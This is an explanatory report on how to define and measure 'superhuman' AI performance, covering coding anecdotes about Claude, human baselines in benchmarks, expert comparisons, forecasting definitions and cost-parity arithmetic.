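# What "superhuman" means for AI at coding and other tasks

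## The disagreement over the word "superhuman"

A "superhuman" AI system does some task better than people do. In chess, the standard example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The strongest programs today are rated about 3700 on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against one another. The best human is rated about 2840 and an average serious player about 1500, so nobody disputes the word there. Most work has no such rating. People may call a program that writes software or reads X-rays superhuman because it is faster than humans, cheaper, more accurate, or able to do things they cannot. Much of the argument now concerns software, because AI companies use AI to write the code for building their next AI systems, and forecasters try to predict when AI will be superhuman at that.

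Around the turn of 2026, the programmer Brendan Long started a short exchange about the word "superhuman" on the forum LessWrong. Long wrote that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was perhaps already superhuman at coding, though software engineering involves more than coding. Claude had written the code for Long's RSS reader, a program that collects new articles from many websites in one place, in about 400 commits (saved batches of changes). Long planned much of the high-level design and sometimes pushed for a simpler one, but otherwise felt "like a product manager", describing features as fast as possible. After the first day, Long mostly accepted Claude's changes without reading them, and later had to undo or repair only a few. Claude also produced a whole Android app from a single prompt. Long used a $100 subscription for all of this work.

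One commenter found it hard to judge whether Claude was superhuman at coding. Claude knew more than the commenter without looking anything up, worked faster, never tired and could work on several things at once. But a single piece of its output was at best what a 90th-percentile programmer would write. It did not come up with the clever solutions people associate with the game programmer John Carmack or the computer scientist Donald Knuth, and its solutions were sometimes worse than the commenter's own. The commenter wanted to keep "superhuman" for when Claude "can do something humans cannot modulo time and cost", meaning something people could not do even with more time or money.

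Long and the commenter disagreed about little except the word "superhuman". Both thought Claude was much faster than a person, and Long did not contest the 90th percentile figure. Both also found its judgement about how to approach a problem weak. The commenter had watched Claude pursue a bad idea, unable to see that it was bad, and Long had caught it writing its own text-matching patterns to parse web pages when good tools for the job already existed. Another participant thought Claude's taste was usually pretty good, though below the 90th percentile of people with experience in the field, and blamed poor steering over long stretches of work. Long used "superhuman at coding" to mean that once Claude knows what needs doing, it does it about as well as a human and much faster. Long did not call it superhuman at software engineering as a whole, because an expert would sometimes choose a better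 approach.

The 90th percentile was one programmer's impression, and other evidence from the same weeks suggests a higher ranking. Opus 4.5 outperformed all human candidates on Anthropic's internal engineering exam, according to daily.dev's summary of the company's launch announcement. The two findings are compatible because exam problems are defined in advance, and Long found Claude strong when someone else had already defined the problem.

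The complaint about judgement is more out of date. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) recalls Opus 4.5 as the first model whose default result in Anthropic's coding tool was generally right, and writes that its successor Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have taste that "almost exactly matches my own". Long's follow-up post, *My RSS Reader is Done*, reports another thousand commits and an app that works reliably and is open to the public. Neither report would change the commenter's mind, though, because a model with the taste of one experienced developer still does what an experienced developer could do.

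### Strength, effort and scope

Another LessWrong writer has split the word's meaning along two axes, strength and effort. Strength is how good the results are compared with people's. It ranges from better than the average person, through better than the average expert and better than all but the very best, to better than everyone, as chess programs are. CheXNet, a 2017 model for detecting pneumonia, is harder to place. In its study, it did better than three of the four radiologists who took part and worse than the fourth. Since fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, it was still better at the task than 99% of humanity.

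Effort is what a result costs. In late 2024, OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles that most people find easy. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, average about 64%. But o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for about $5. So o3 beat the average worker on strength but required about 600 times as much effort.

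Positions on the effort axis change quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, cites estimates that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen between 5-fold and 13-fold a year since 2023. At those rates, a 600-fold gap would close in two and a half to four years, even with no gain in strength.

The same writer noticed that many tasks have further dimensions of their own. In persuasion, for example, a system might be superhuman at getting people to donate $5 and hopeless at getting them to join a monastery. Such details determine what counts as the task, so it makes sense to group them as a third axis, scope. Almost any program is superhuman at something if the task is narrow enough. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 beat a top professional team in a best-of-three match, but only with a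 very limited choice of characters. Long's claim held for coding but not for software engineering. Genewein and colleagues reserve "artificial superintelligence" for systems with superhuman ability across virtually all tasks that interest people. Their definition excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Three meanings

*Cost-adjusted parity* means matching human quality on a task without using more money or time than a human would. Long's usage comes closest to this, since it treats AI as equal to a person in quality and better only in speed. The condition about money matters because fast work is not always cheap. Monperrus, who calls AI superhuman at most digital tasks, also observes that for a growing set of tasks in 2026 it can cost more than human workers. In one of his examples, a person skims a 40-page report and gets the main point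 in ten minutes, while an agent may read every page and then reason at length.

*Quality superiority* means producing better results than a stated group of humans, up to and including the best of them. Whether a system qualifies depends on the group chosen. One Useful Thing's *Superhuman?*, an essay from the period of GPT-4, sets the bar at most humans, or even most experts. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, sets it at far better than the top humans. A system that beats nine in ten experts meets the first standard but not the second. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an older ranking of such levels, calls a program "high-human" if it performs as well as exceptionally competent people and "superhuman" if it always wins. It rates computer chess as high-human just before 1996 and superhuman in 2006. Even in chess, the date when computers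 became superhuman depends on whether one victory over the champion is enough.

*Ability no human has* means doing something that humans could not do even with far more time and money. The commenter uses "superhuman" in this sense. Genewein and colleagues set a similar standard for superintelligence, which is to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also comes close to this sense, with a definition that includes useful tasks "outside the human domain".

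A computer adds billions of times faster than a person, and Arbital counts that as strongly superhuman. The commenter would not, because enough clerks would reach the same total. Opus 4.5, as Long and the commenter described it, arguably has cost-adjusted parity at coding. It has quality superiority over most programmers but not the best, and it shows no ability that humans lack.

### What people measure

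Long and the commenter were comparing impressions. Anyone who wants to test such a claim needs a few terms.

The system being tested is usually an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files, with little or no human oversight. Opus 4.5 on its own is a model that takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when given a tool that lets it edit Long's files and run the results. The difference matters for measurement because the same model can do better or worse with different tools.

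The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* defines a benchmark as a standardised test that evaluates and compares AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. ARC-AGI is one example. A benchmark score by itself ranks AI systems against each other but gives no information about how well people do the same tasks.

Comparing a model with humans requires people to take the test too, and their measured performance is the human baseline. A baseline reflects the particular people tested and the conditions they worked under. CheXNet's, for example, came from four radiologists. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test. Readers of the other 48 cannot tell whether the humans were hurrying,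 so they cannot check a claim of cost-adjusted parity. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) had already argued that claims of superhuman performance on language tests lacked adequate grounding. It asked researchers to state how many people answered each question, what training they had, and whether the human score was an average or a majority vote. A majority vote usually scores higher than the average individual, so that choice alone can decide whether a model counts as having beaten humans.

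Inference means running a trained model to get an output, and inference cost is the price of the computing required. It excludes the far larger one-time cost of training. The $3,000 that o3 needed per puzzle was inference cost. The model used 5.7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) over 100 puzzles. To place a system on the effort axis, a tester compares its inference cost with a person's pay for the same task.

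A time horizon measures a model's ability by task length. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, then fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the people took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the example of Opus 4.5, which METR, the research organisation that devised the measure, put at 4 hours 50 minutes. That figure refers to how long the tasks take people, whereas the 30-minute autonomous coding sessions in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, through which it mentions consistent performance, refer to how long the model itself works.

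### Why forecasters need a definition

A loose word does little harm in conversation, because people can ask each other what they mean, as Long and the commenter did. A forecast has to be clear on its own when its date arrives. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open gives scores only after the outcome is known and the question has resolved, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, and a question can resolve only if people can tell whether the event happened.

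*‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a set of guidelines for people who propose forecasting questions, recommends a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to give it a definite answer. "Will AI be superhuman at coding by the start of 2026?" fails because even a clairvoyant who had watched every one of Long's sessions with Claude would have to ask which meaning of "superhuman" the questioner had in mind. The answer is yes on Long's meaning and no on the commenter's.

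*Best practices for question writing*, part of a project on forecasting AI, lists ambiguity first among the ways a question can fail, with "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an example. Plainer words can be ambiguous too. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the question of whether Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, will "expand" to London. A press release, a testing permit and a paying passenger could each count as expansion, and they happen months apart. Two forecasters could therefore expect exactly the same events and still publish different dates.

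A precise question can fail to measure the ability it is meant to track. In the discussion under the essay on strength and effort, one participant had little interest in when a "human-level novelist" would exist, and preferred to ask in what year an AI-written book would first be a *New York Times* bestseller. Anyone could check the answer, but readers might refuse to buy such a book however good it was, so the answer might reflect their attitudes rather than the AI's ability. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, tries to be precise while staying close to the ability itself. Its definition of a "superhuman coder" includes figures for speed, number of copies and computing power.

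## Better than which humans?

A claim that an AI does better work than humans is incomplete unless it specifies which humans. Tests of AI use five main groups. From least to most skilled, they are the average person, who has no training in the task; the baseliner, whom testers pay to attempt the same tasks as the AI; the typical expert, who does such work for a living; the best living expert; and the best team of experts. The baseliner's place in this order is the least certain, because testers hire very different people. Some have paid strangers online less than $4 an hour, and others have recruited researchers who had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

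### Chess and X-rays

In chess, the best programs are so far ahead of humans that the choice of comparison group hardly matters. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, a player rated d Elo points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game. The best programs are rated about 3700, which is 860 above the best human, so that person should score less than one point in a hundred games against them. By contrast, one estimate puts Deep Blue at about 2850, which would give it an expected score of about 51% against today's best player.

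The Elo scale still works at 3700 because programs also play each other. A program that beats other programs gains rating points even if no human could win a game against any of them. Most tests of AI, however, compare the system only with the people who took part.

In 2017, CheXNet beat three of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on X-rays, but a comparison this small can hardly distinguish a middling radiologist from an excellent one. If the better reader always wins, a program exactly as good as the median radiologist would beat exactly three of four randomly chosen radiologists 25% of the time. A program better than 90% of radiologists would do so 29% of the time.

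A bigger study would help compare the program with typical radiologists, but comparing it with the best living radiologist would still be a problem. If even one radiologist somewhere could beat the program, it would not count as better than the best. It would then meet that standard when that radiologist retired, even though it hadn't improved.

### Levels of AGI

*Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), expresses a similar ladder in percentiles. It rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it covers. The table below shows the performance scale, with some of the narrow, single-purpose systems that the paper places on it. The table omits Level 0, which is for software without AI.

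| Level | Standard | Narrow examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; the language models of 2023, for short essays and simple coding |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
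| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold |

The words "skilled adults" limit the comparison to people who have the relevant skill. To rate a system's English writing, for example, Morris and colleagues would compare it only with literate adults who are fluent in English. By that rule, CheXNet would rate as Competent because it beat three out of four radiologists, even though it outperforms 99% of humanity.

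Morris and colleagues do not always follow the rule. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. But most people draw poorly, so this comparison shows only that DALL-E 2 beats the average person. Professional illustrators might rank it far lower.

Level 5 also combines two of the meanings that this report keeps apart, quality superiority and ability no human has. Stockfish is at Level 5 because it plays chess better than anyone. Morris and colleagues point out that a system able to do something people cannot do, such as communicate with animals, would also outperform every human. In their scheme, "artificial superintelligence" is Level 5 performance over a wide range of tasks. They don't specify what share of tasks this requires, but they expect it to be very high, though below 100%, since people are not consistent across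 all tasks either.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer Google DeepMind framework with some of the same authors, uses a different comparison group. It proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. This group is sensible for attention or memory, but it would be very easy to beat at coding because most such adults cannot program. A system that could write a short working script would rank near the top of that sample and might still be below the median of skilled programmers.

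Burnell and colleagues also explain why their highest profile uses the 99th percentile of the sample instead of its best member. A maximum's error margin is hard to estimate, and the maximum tends to rise as the sample grows, so the best of 5,000 people will usually outperform the best of 50 from the same population. They add that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability, so even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny.

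### How a baseline makes a superhuman score

SuperGLUE, a benchmark of ten language tasks, shows how a weak human baseline can make AI systems look superhuman. By 2023, the best systems had beaten its human scores on six of the ten tasks. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues examined where those human scores came from.

On almost every task, humans and systems answered different sets of questions. The systems took the full test, while for most tasks the humans answered a random 100 questions from it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, those 100 questions were 3% of the test. Humans scored 89.0 and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4. With only 100 questions, the human score has a standard error of about three points, so chance alone could account for most of the lead.

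Pay also varied widely. Workers on six of the tasks earned $23.75 an hour, but those on ReCoRD, a reading task, averaged $3.60. Tedeschi and colleagues suggest that this low pay may partly explain why systems beat them by so much. Some of the official answers were also wrong. For a question about what affects changes in an object's motion, "Mass of the object" was marked correct and "The object's mass" incorrect. A system trained on thousands of similar questions may learn the habits of the people who wrote the answer key, and so gain a point that a careful person would lose.

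None of this proves that the humans were better. Tedeschi and colleagues write that nobody could claim human superiority either without tests under the right conditions. But in these results, "superhuman" meant better than the people whose scores served as the human baseline, not better than experts. Those people were mostly online workers with little training, and on most of the tasks they had answered only a small part of the test.

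Well-paid and capable baseliners can also give a misleading result if they lack experience with the particular work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested this on issues (requests for a fix or a change) in METR's own code. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the METR staff who maintained it. The easiest issue for the staff, adding simple comments to ten files, took them less than five minutes. A contractor took 93 minutes and did not get full marks. Contractors often did not know the tools in use, and had to ask, for example, what DVC was (a program that tracks versions of data).

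The models of the time failed that issue in all 30 attempts, but suppose an AI agent had finished it in half an hour. It would have taken a third of the contractor's time and at least six times the staff's. A company deciding whether to give the work to AI should use the staff's time, because the staff would otherwise do it. The contractor's time is closer to what a new hire would need in the first week.

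Comparisons with humans can also understate an AI system's ability. Most of the tasks that METR uses to measure AI need little background knowledge, and Kwa and colleagues think the experts who were timed on them were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. An AI system that does worse than those experts could still do better than a typical engineer.

Judges differ, as baseliners do. When Kwa and colleagues had people score solutions to the METR issues, different maintainers' scores had correlations of 88% to 91%, and for contractors the figure was 50% to 60%. If judges cannot agree on which of two solutions is better, a small lead for the AI or the human means very little.

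A group of ordinary people can be harder to beat than one person. *TasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how food tastes, includes a test of which of two products a panel of consumers would rate higher. The median panelist predicted the rest of the panel correctly 65.0% of the time, and the best model did slightly better on the same pairs, at 66.1%. But averaging several people's ratings cancels out much of their individual taste, and on a wider set of pairs the model was only about as good as a panel of two. Most of SuperGLUE's human scores are also group scores, because they came from majority votes among people who answered separately.

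Readers can allow for such differences only if testers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them. It also asks developers to describe the resources people could use and any differences between the human test and the AI's. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. Reporting elsewhere falls far short of this standard. In the *HumanVQA* audit of image-and-text benchmarks, 47 of the 49 reports with a human baseline gave a numerical score, but only one gave the resolution of the screen on which people saw the images.

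### Tests against experts

Experts do better on a task when they have more time, so a comparison with them also depends on how long they get. One example is RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR, such as writing a script that trains a model or making existing code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and 1 matches the task designers' solution. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a companion to *AI 2027*, reports a median human score of 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, reached about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best one. That was five times the median human score at two hours, and slightly below it at eight.

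For their forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic used a much higher bar of 1.5, their estimate of what the best human would average. About 95% of human attempts fell below it. Some of the attempts above it were lucky or were on a task where high scores are easier, so fewer than one person in twenty could average 1.5. These figures are outdated as a measure of AI, but they still show that the same people's work can produce a human bar of 0.12, 0.66 or 1.5.

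Programming contests compare AI with strong programmers who are trying to win. In July 2025 an OpenAI model came second in a ten-hour final held by the Japanese contest site AtCoder, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. In September 2025 OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the ICPC World Finals, the university championship, within the five-hour limit, while the best human team solved 11. The models did better than the best team, but each team is three students sharing one computer, and professionals may not enter. Contest problems are also short and have answers that a machine can check.

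A more recent test, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), used professional researchers and more open-ended work. It measured part of research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. The test fixed the research problem in advance and measured only how well people and models designed experiments and drew conclusions. In one task, written as an example, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose the 500 million that will best train a small language model.

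The researcher, human or AI, does not write any code. Each run goes as follows:

1. The researcher describes an experiment in words.
2. A coding agent, which is the same for everyone, carries it out and reports the results.
3. The researcher uses the report to plan another experiment.
4. This continues until the run has used 40 hours of computing on one high-end AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

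Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to their tasks. They paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt at each became the human baseline.

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Efficiency here depends on how much computing time experiments use to reach a given score. If the best human's experiments use 40 hours and a model's use 20, the model is twice as efficient.

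The quality of the final results was much closer. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best human's solution scores 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.31. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.13, but its interval began at 0.94, so it may have been no better than the humans. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023.

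Part of the reason is how the efficiency figure works. Once a model has passed the best human score, a direct comparison with humans measures how early it passed but not how much higher it went on to score. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing the newest models with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and converting the result into human units. Even so, the 2.3 measures how quickly Opus 5.5 gets results, while its advantage in quality is the 1.14, which is real but small.

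On TasteVal's eight tasks, Opus 5.5 has clearly passed the typical expert, but TasteVal cannot show whether it has passed the best living one. The 24 experts made 24 attempts, an average of three per task. The best of three people chosen at random from a profession will, on average, be at its 75th percentile. The best of ten would be at about the 91st, so with ten people per task the model's lead would shrink even though the model had not changed. The experts did come from a strong pool, which included people who had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

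### Levels above every living human

Some forecasts need levels above the best human. AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group that published *AI 2027*, calls an AI a "superhuman AI researcher" if its research taste matches that of the best researcher at the company developing it and it can also do all the company's coding. "Superhuman" here therefore starts at matching the best human. The next milestone is the *superintelligent AI researcher* (SIAR), whose lead over the best researcher must be twice the best researcher's lead over the median one.

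To make "twice as much" exact, AI Futures converts ability into standard deviations, the usual unit for how far something lies from the middle of a bell curve. First, find what percentage of researchers the AI outperforms. Then find how many standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve that percentage corresponds to. If s stands for the result, the definition is:

s(SIAR) − s(top) = 2 × [s(top) − s(median)]

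The threshold exceeds the top researcher's value by twice the gap between the top and median researchers. The median is zero by definition, so the threshold is three times the top researcher's value. If the top researcher is at the 99.9th percentile, or 3.09 standard deviations above the median, the threshold is 9.27 standard deviations. On a bell curve, about one person in 10^20 is that far above the median. Roughly 100 billion people have ever lived, so finding one such researcher would take about a billion times as many. AI Futures deals with this by imagining an unlimited supply of researchers from parallel Earths.

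*Artificial superintelligence* (ASI) extends the rule to virtually all cognitive tasks. The gap between an ASI and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. AI Futures also says an ASI could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States at that level of quality, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

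The figure of 9.27 standard deviations probably doesn't measure anything. Nobody has observed a person close to that level, so we can't check what such a researcher could do. The figure also depends heavily on how many researchers the company has. In a company with 100 researchers, the best would be at about the 99th percentile, which puts the threshold at 6.98 standard deviations, or one person in 670 billion. In a company with 10,000, the best would be at about the 99.99th percentile, which puts it at 11.16, or one person in 3 × 10^28. Hiring more researchers could therefore make a company's AI fall short of the milestone.

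AI Futures addresses a version of this problem in its definition of ASI. It defines the "median professional" as the median that would result if everyone who took the SAT, the American college admission test, had trained for the profession. This keeps the threshold from depending on how many people do a job or how good they are, but nobody can observe that hypothetical profession either.

Chess allows a rough check, because its rating scale extends past humans. If the median is the average serious player, at 1500, the best human is 1,340 rating points higher, and the rule puts the threshold at 2840 + 2,680 = 5520. The best chess programs, at 3700, are far below that, even though no human has a chance against them. But if the median is a player at 2400, the rating needed for the title of International Master, the gap is only 440 points and the threshold falls to 3720, which the best programs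 have almost reached. Both choices of median are defensible, so how close the programs are to the threshold depends heavily on which one is used.

The definition is more useful if each step corresponds to some measurable output. Suppose that the best researcher learns four times as much from each hour of computing as the median researcher, and that each standard deviation, including those beyond the best researcher, multiplies the amount by the same factor. A SIAR would then learn 16 times as much as the best researcher. In principle, a test like TasteVal could check whether an AI learns that much, without parallel Earths. But the figure of 16 depends mostly on the assumption of equal factors, which human data cannot confirm beyond the best human.

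### Uneven skill and hostile opponents

A model can have a high average score and still have serious weaknesses. In the TasteVal runs, the strongest human experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results, yet its estimated efficiency was 1.7 times that of the human baseline. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to devise their own measure of progress, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall was not statistically significant. The human experts had also worked with the scoring method in view, so 0.54 probably understates the model's efficiency relative to theirs. But real research rarely has a clear score, and a model that depends on one may lose much of its advantage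 there.

Humans have uneven skills too. A surgeon who cannot cook can still be an expert surgeon, and an AI can likewise be superhuman at a task despite weaknesses outside it. A weakness within the task matters more, and how much depends on whether someone else can compensate for it. For example, a colleague can rerun Fable 5.1's experiments to check whether the results were due to chance. If no one does, the whole project may end up pursuing a chance result.

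A weakness can matter much more when opponents target it. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human in ordinary play. He used a tactic he had learned from the games of another program, which found it by searching for ways to beat KataGo. Pelrine slowly surrounded one of KataGo's groups of stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board. KataGo missed the danger, which a human player would probably have seen.

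A LessWrong post, *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”*, divides AI progress in games into four stages. In the first, the AI is worse than the top humans. In the second, it beats them in normal play. In the third, humans discover special tactics that defeat it. In the fourth, even those tactics fail, as in chess. The post's main example of a program that humans could still defeat is AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II. It beat Serral, then the top player, in a best-of-five match, but lost to humans who used tactics designed against AI. The post's question is whether such a program should count as superhuman.

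A reply to the post argues that the answer depends on whether the task has an opponent. Suppose an AI succeeds 95% of the time and the best human 90%. If nobody is trying to cause failures, the AI is better, and it matters little which situations it fails in. But an opponent who can steer the game into those situations may win nearly every time. Training can encourage this weakness because it often rewards a high average win rate. Human tournament players tend to prefer strategies that are slightly weaker but harder to exploit.

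The reply suggests replacing the single label with two measurements: the highest-ranked person whom the AI beats more than 40% of the time, and the lowest-ranked person who beats the AI more than 60% of the time. A modern chess program beats the world champion more than 40% of the time, and nobody beats it more than 60% of the time. In 2023, KataGo also beat the world's best Go player more than 40% of the time, but an amateur could beat it more than 60% of the time. The gap between the two people's rankings shows how exploitable a system is, which its average win rate does not.

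Most programming has no opponent, so it is usually fair to compare models and humans on average performance. If a model's code for Brendan Long's RSS reader fails on one unusual website in twenty, Long can fix it. Security software is different because attackers choose the inputs. A model that writes safer code on average than the best human could still make one predictable kind of mistake, and anyone who learned to recognise it could break into every program that contains it.

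## The same quality, faster or cheaper

Testing an AI system for cost-adjusted parity (human quality for no more money or time) requires measuring the total money and time its work takes. The price of one attempt is usually easy to find, but attempts often fail, and someone has to identify the failures.

Erol and colleagues account for the failures with a measure they call cost-of-pass. As Erol, El and colleagues (2025) define it in *Cost-of-Pass*, it is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that the attempt is correct. Their figure covers only the AI's side of the work. Adding the cost of checking gives the expected cost of an accepted result:

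expected cost = (cost per attempt + cost of checking) / (chance that an attempt is accepted)

The AI has parity on cost if this comes to no more than a human's hourly wage times the hours the human would need.

Suppose a programmer who earns $100 an hour takes 8 hours to do a task, so the task costs $800. An AI attempt costs $20 and succeeds half the time, so an accepted result takes two attempts on average. If the programmer needs one hour to check each attempt, the AI result costs ($20 + $100) / 0.5 = $240. If checking takes four hours, it costs ($20 + $400) / 0.5 = $840, more than the programmer's $800. The two methods cost the same when checking takes 3.8 hours. In every case, the AI attempts account for only $40 of the total, and the rest is the cost of checking.

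Time works the same way. If each attempt takes the AI half an hour, an accepted result takes 3 hours on average with the short check and 9 hours with the long one, compared with 8 hours for the programmer.

### What the formula assumes

Dividing by the success rate is correct only if retries are independent, meaning that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success. In practice, they often aren't. Suppose the AI always succeeds on half of a company's tasks and always fails on the other half. Its success rate is 50%, but retrying never helps, so cost-of-pass is infinite for the tasks it fails. The sensible policy is to try each task once and give the failures to the programmer. With one hour of checking, the average cost per task is then $20 + $100 + half of $800, or $520 instead of $240.

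The formula also assumes that people throw failed attempts away. If the programmer can repair a failed attempt in two hours, trying once and repairing any failure costs $220 on average, slightly less than trying again.

Human work can fail too. Erol and colleagues assume that a qualified expert is nearly always right, so they count only the expert's wages. If the programmer's work needs an hour of review and passes 90% of the time, the same formula gives ($800 + $100) / 0.9 = $1,000, which is more than the AI result costs even with four hours of checking. A comparison that includes the cost of checking only for the AI is therefore biased towards the human.

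Finally, a buyer may prefer an AI that has not reached parity. *UpBench* (2025), a test built on real freelance jobs, compares methods by expected net value, which is the chance of success times the value of the finished task, minus the cost. Suppose a single unchecked AI attempt costs $20 and has a 50% chance of success, while a programmer costs $800 and always succeeds. The AI has the higher expected net value for any task worth less than $1,560. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no damage. If it can, the AI's advantage shrinks or disappears.

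### How much checking costs in practice

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work in 44 occupations, has the best data on checking AI work. On 220 of its tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes, worth $361 at typical wages. Other experts took 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a model's work.

OpenAI's announcement of the test described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than the experts, counting only the model's running time and price. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that GPT-5's speedup falls to between 1.12 and 1.39 when the time experts spend reviewing its work and handling failures is included. An attempt with the model takes 109 minutes including review, and doing the task by hand takes 404, so a success rate of 37.5% would produce both ends of that range. If the expert lets the model try once and then does the failures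 by hand, the average is 109 + 0.625 × 404 = 361 minutes, a speedup of 1.12. If the expert keeps retrying until an attempt passes, the average is 109 / 0.375 = 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39.

These figures probably underestimate GPT-5. They count a success only when a grader preferred the model's work to the expert's, while parity requires only that it be as good. Newer models would also succeed more often. But even a perfect model's work would need review under this procedure, and Lijo calculates that review time limits GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times, however accurate it becomes. A larger speedup would require faster review or less of it.

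How much they should check depends on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm a missed mistake does. In Lijo's model, a reviewer searching steadily takes 5 minutes on average to find a mistake if there is one. Fixing it takes 10 minutes, while missing it takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later. Checking is then no longer worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain a mistake. Above that rate, each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens the ideal check by about 11.5 minutes, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy cuts it from about 12 minutes to about one.

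A reviewer also has to know the error rate. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.85%, the reviewer must check 352 drafts and find no mistakes. Lijo tested the effect of too much trust by having an AI model review AI-written briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Checking fewer figures made the work faster, but it no longer met the "same quality" half of parity.

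AI reviewers are cheap. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out by typing commands. Other AI models criticised the agents' work before they finished. One critic and one round of criticism gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per attempt. Four rounds gave 66.1% at $0.77. The critics cost about $0.14 of that, and most of the rest went on the agent's own work, including revisions.

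By the formula, the extra rounds raise the computing cost of a correct result from $0.75 to $1.16. But if a person must also check each attempt, at $100 per check, the extra rounds lower the total from $160 to $152, because fewer checks end in rejection. The more human checking costs, the more it makes sense to spend on computing beforehand. A third of the attempts still failed after four rounds, so the final check was necessary even with the critics.

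### The Human Cost Parity rule

Forecasters have turned parity into a rule that they can apply to a benchmark. The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, which Epoch AI later analysed with two partner organisations, asked people to predict a year of AI progress on several tests. For a score to count, the AI could not use more computing than "could be purchased with the wages needed to pay a human" for the same task at the same level. Lifland and Jurkovic reprint the procedure and use it in their own forecast:

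1. Estimate what it would cost for humans to solve each question, and rank the questions from cheapest to most expensive. If humans fail a question, include the extra cost of getting them to succeed.
2. If the AI solves N% of the questions, add up the human costs of the cheapest N%.
3. For each question the AI does not solve, add the highest cost found among that cheapest N%.
4. Compare the total with what the AI's computing cost.

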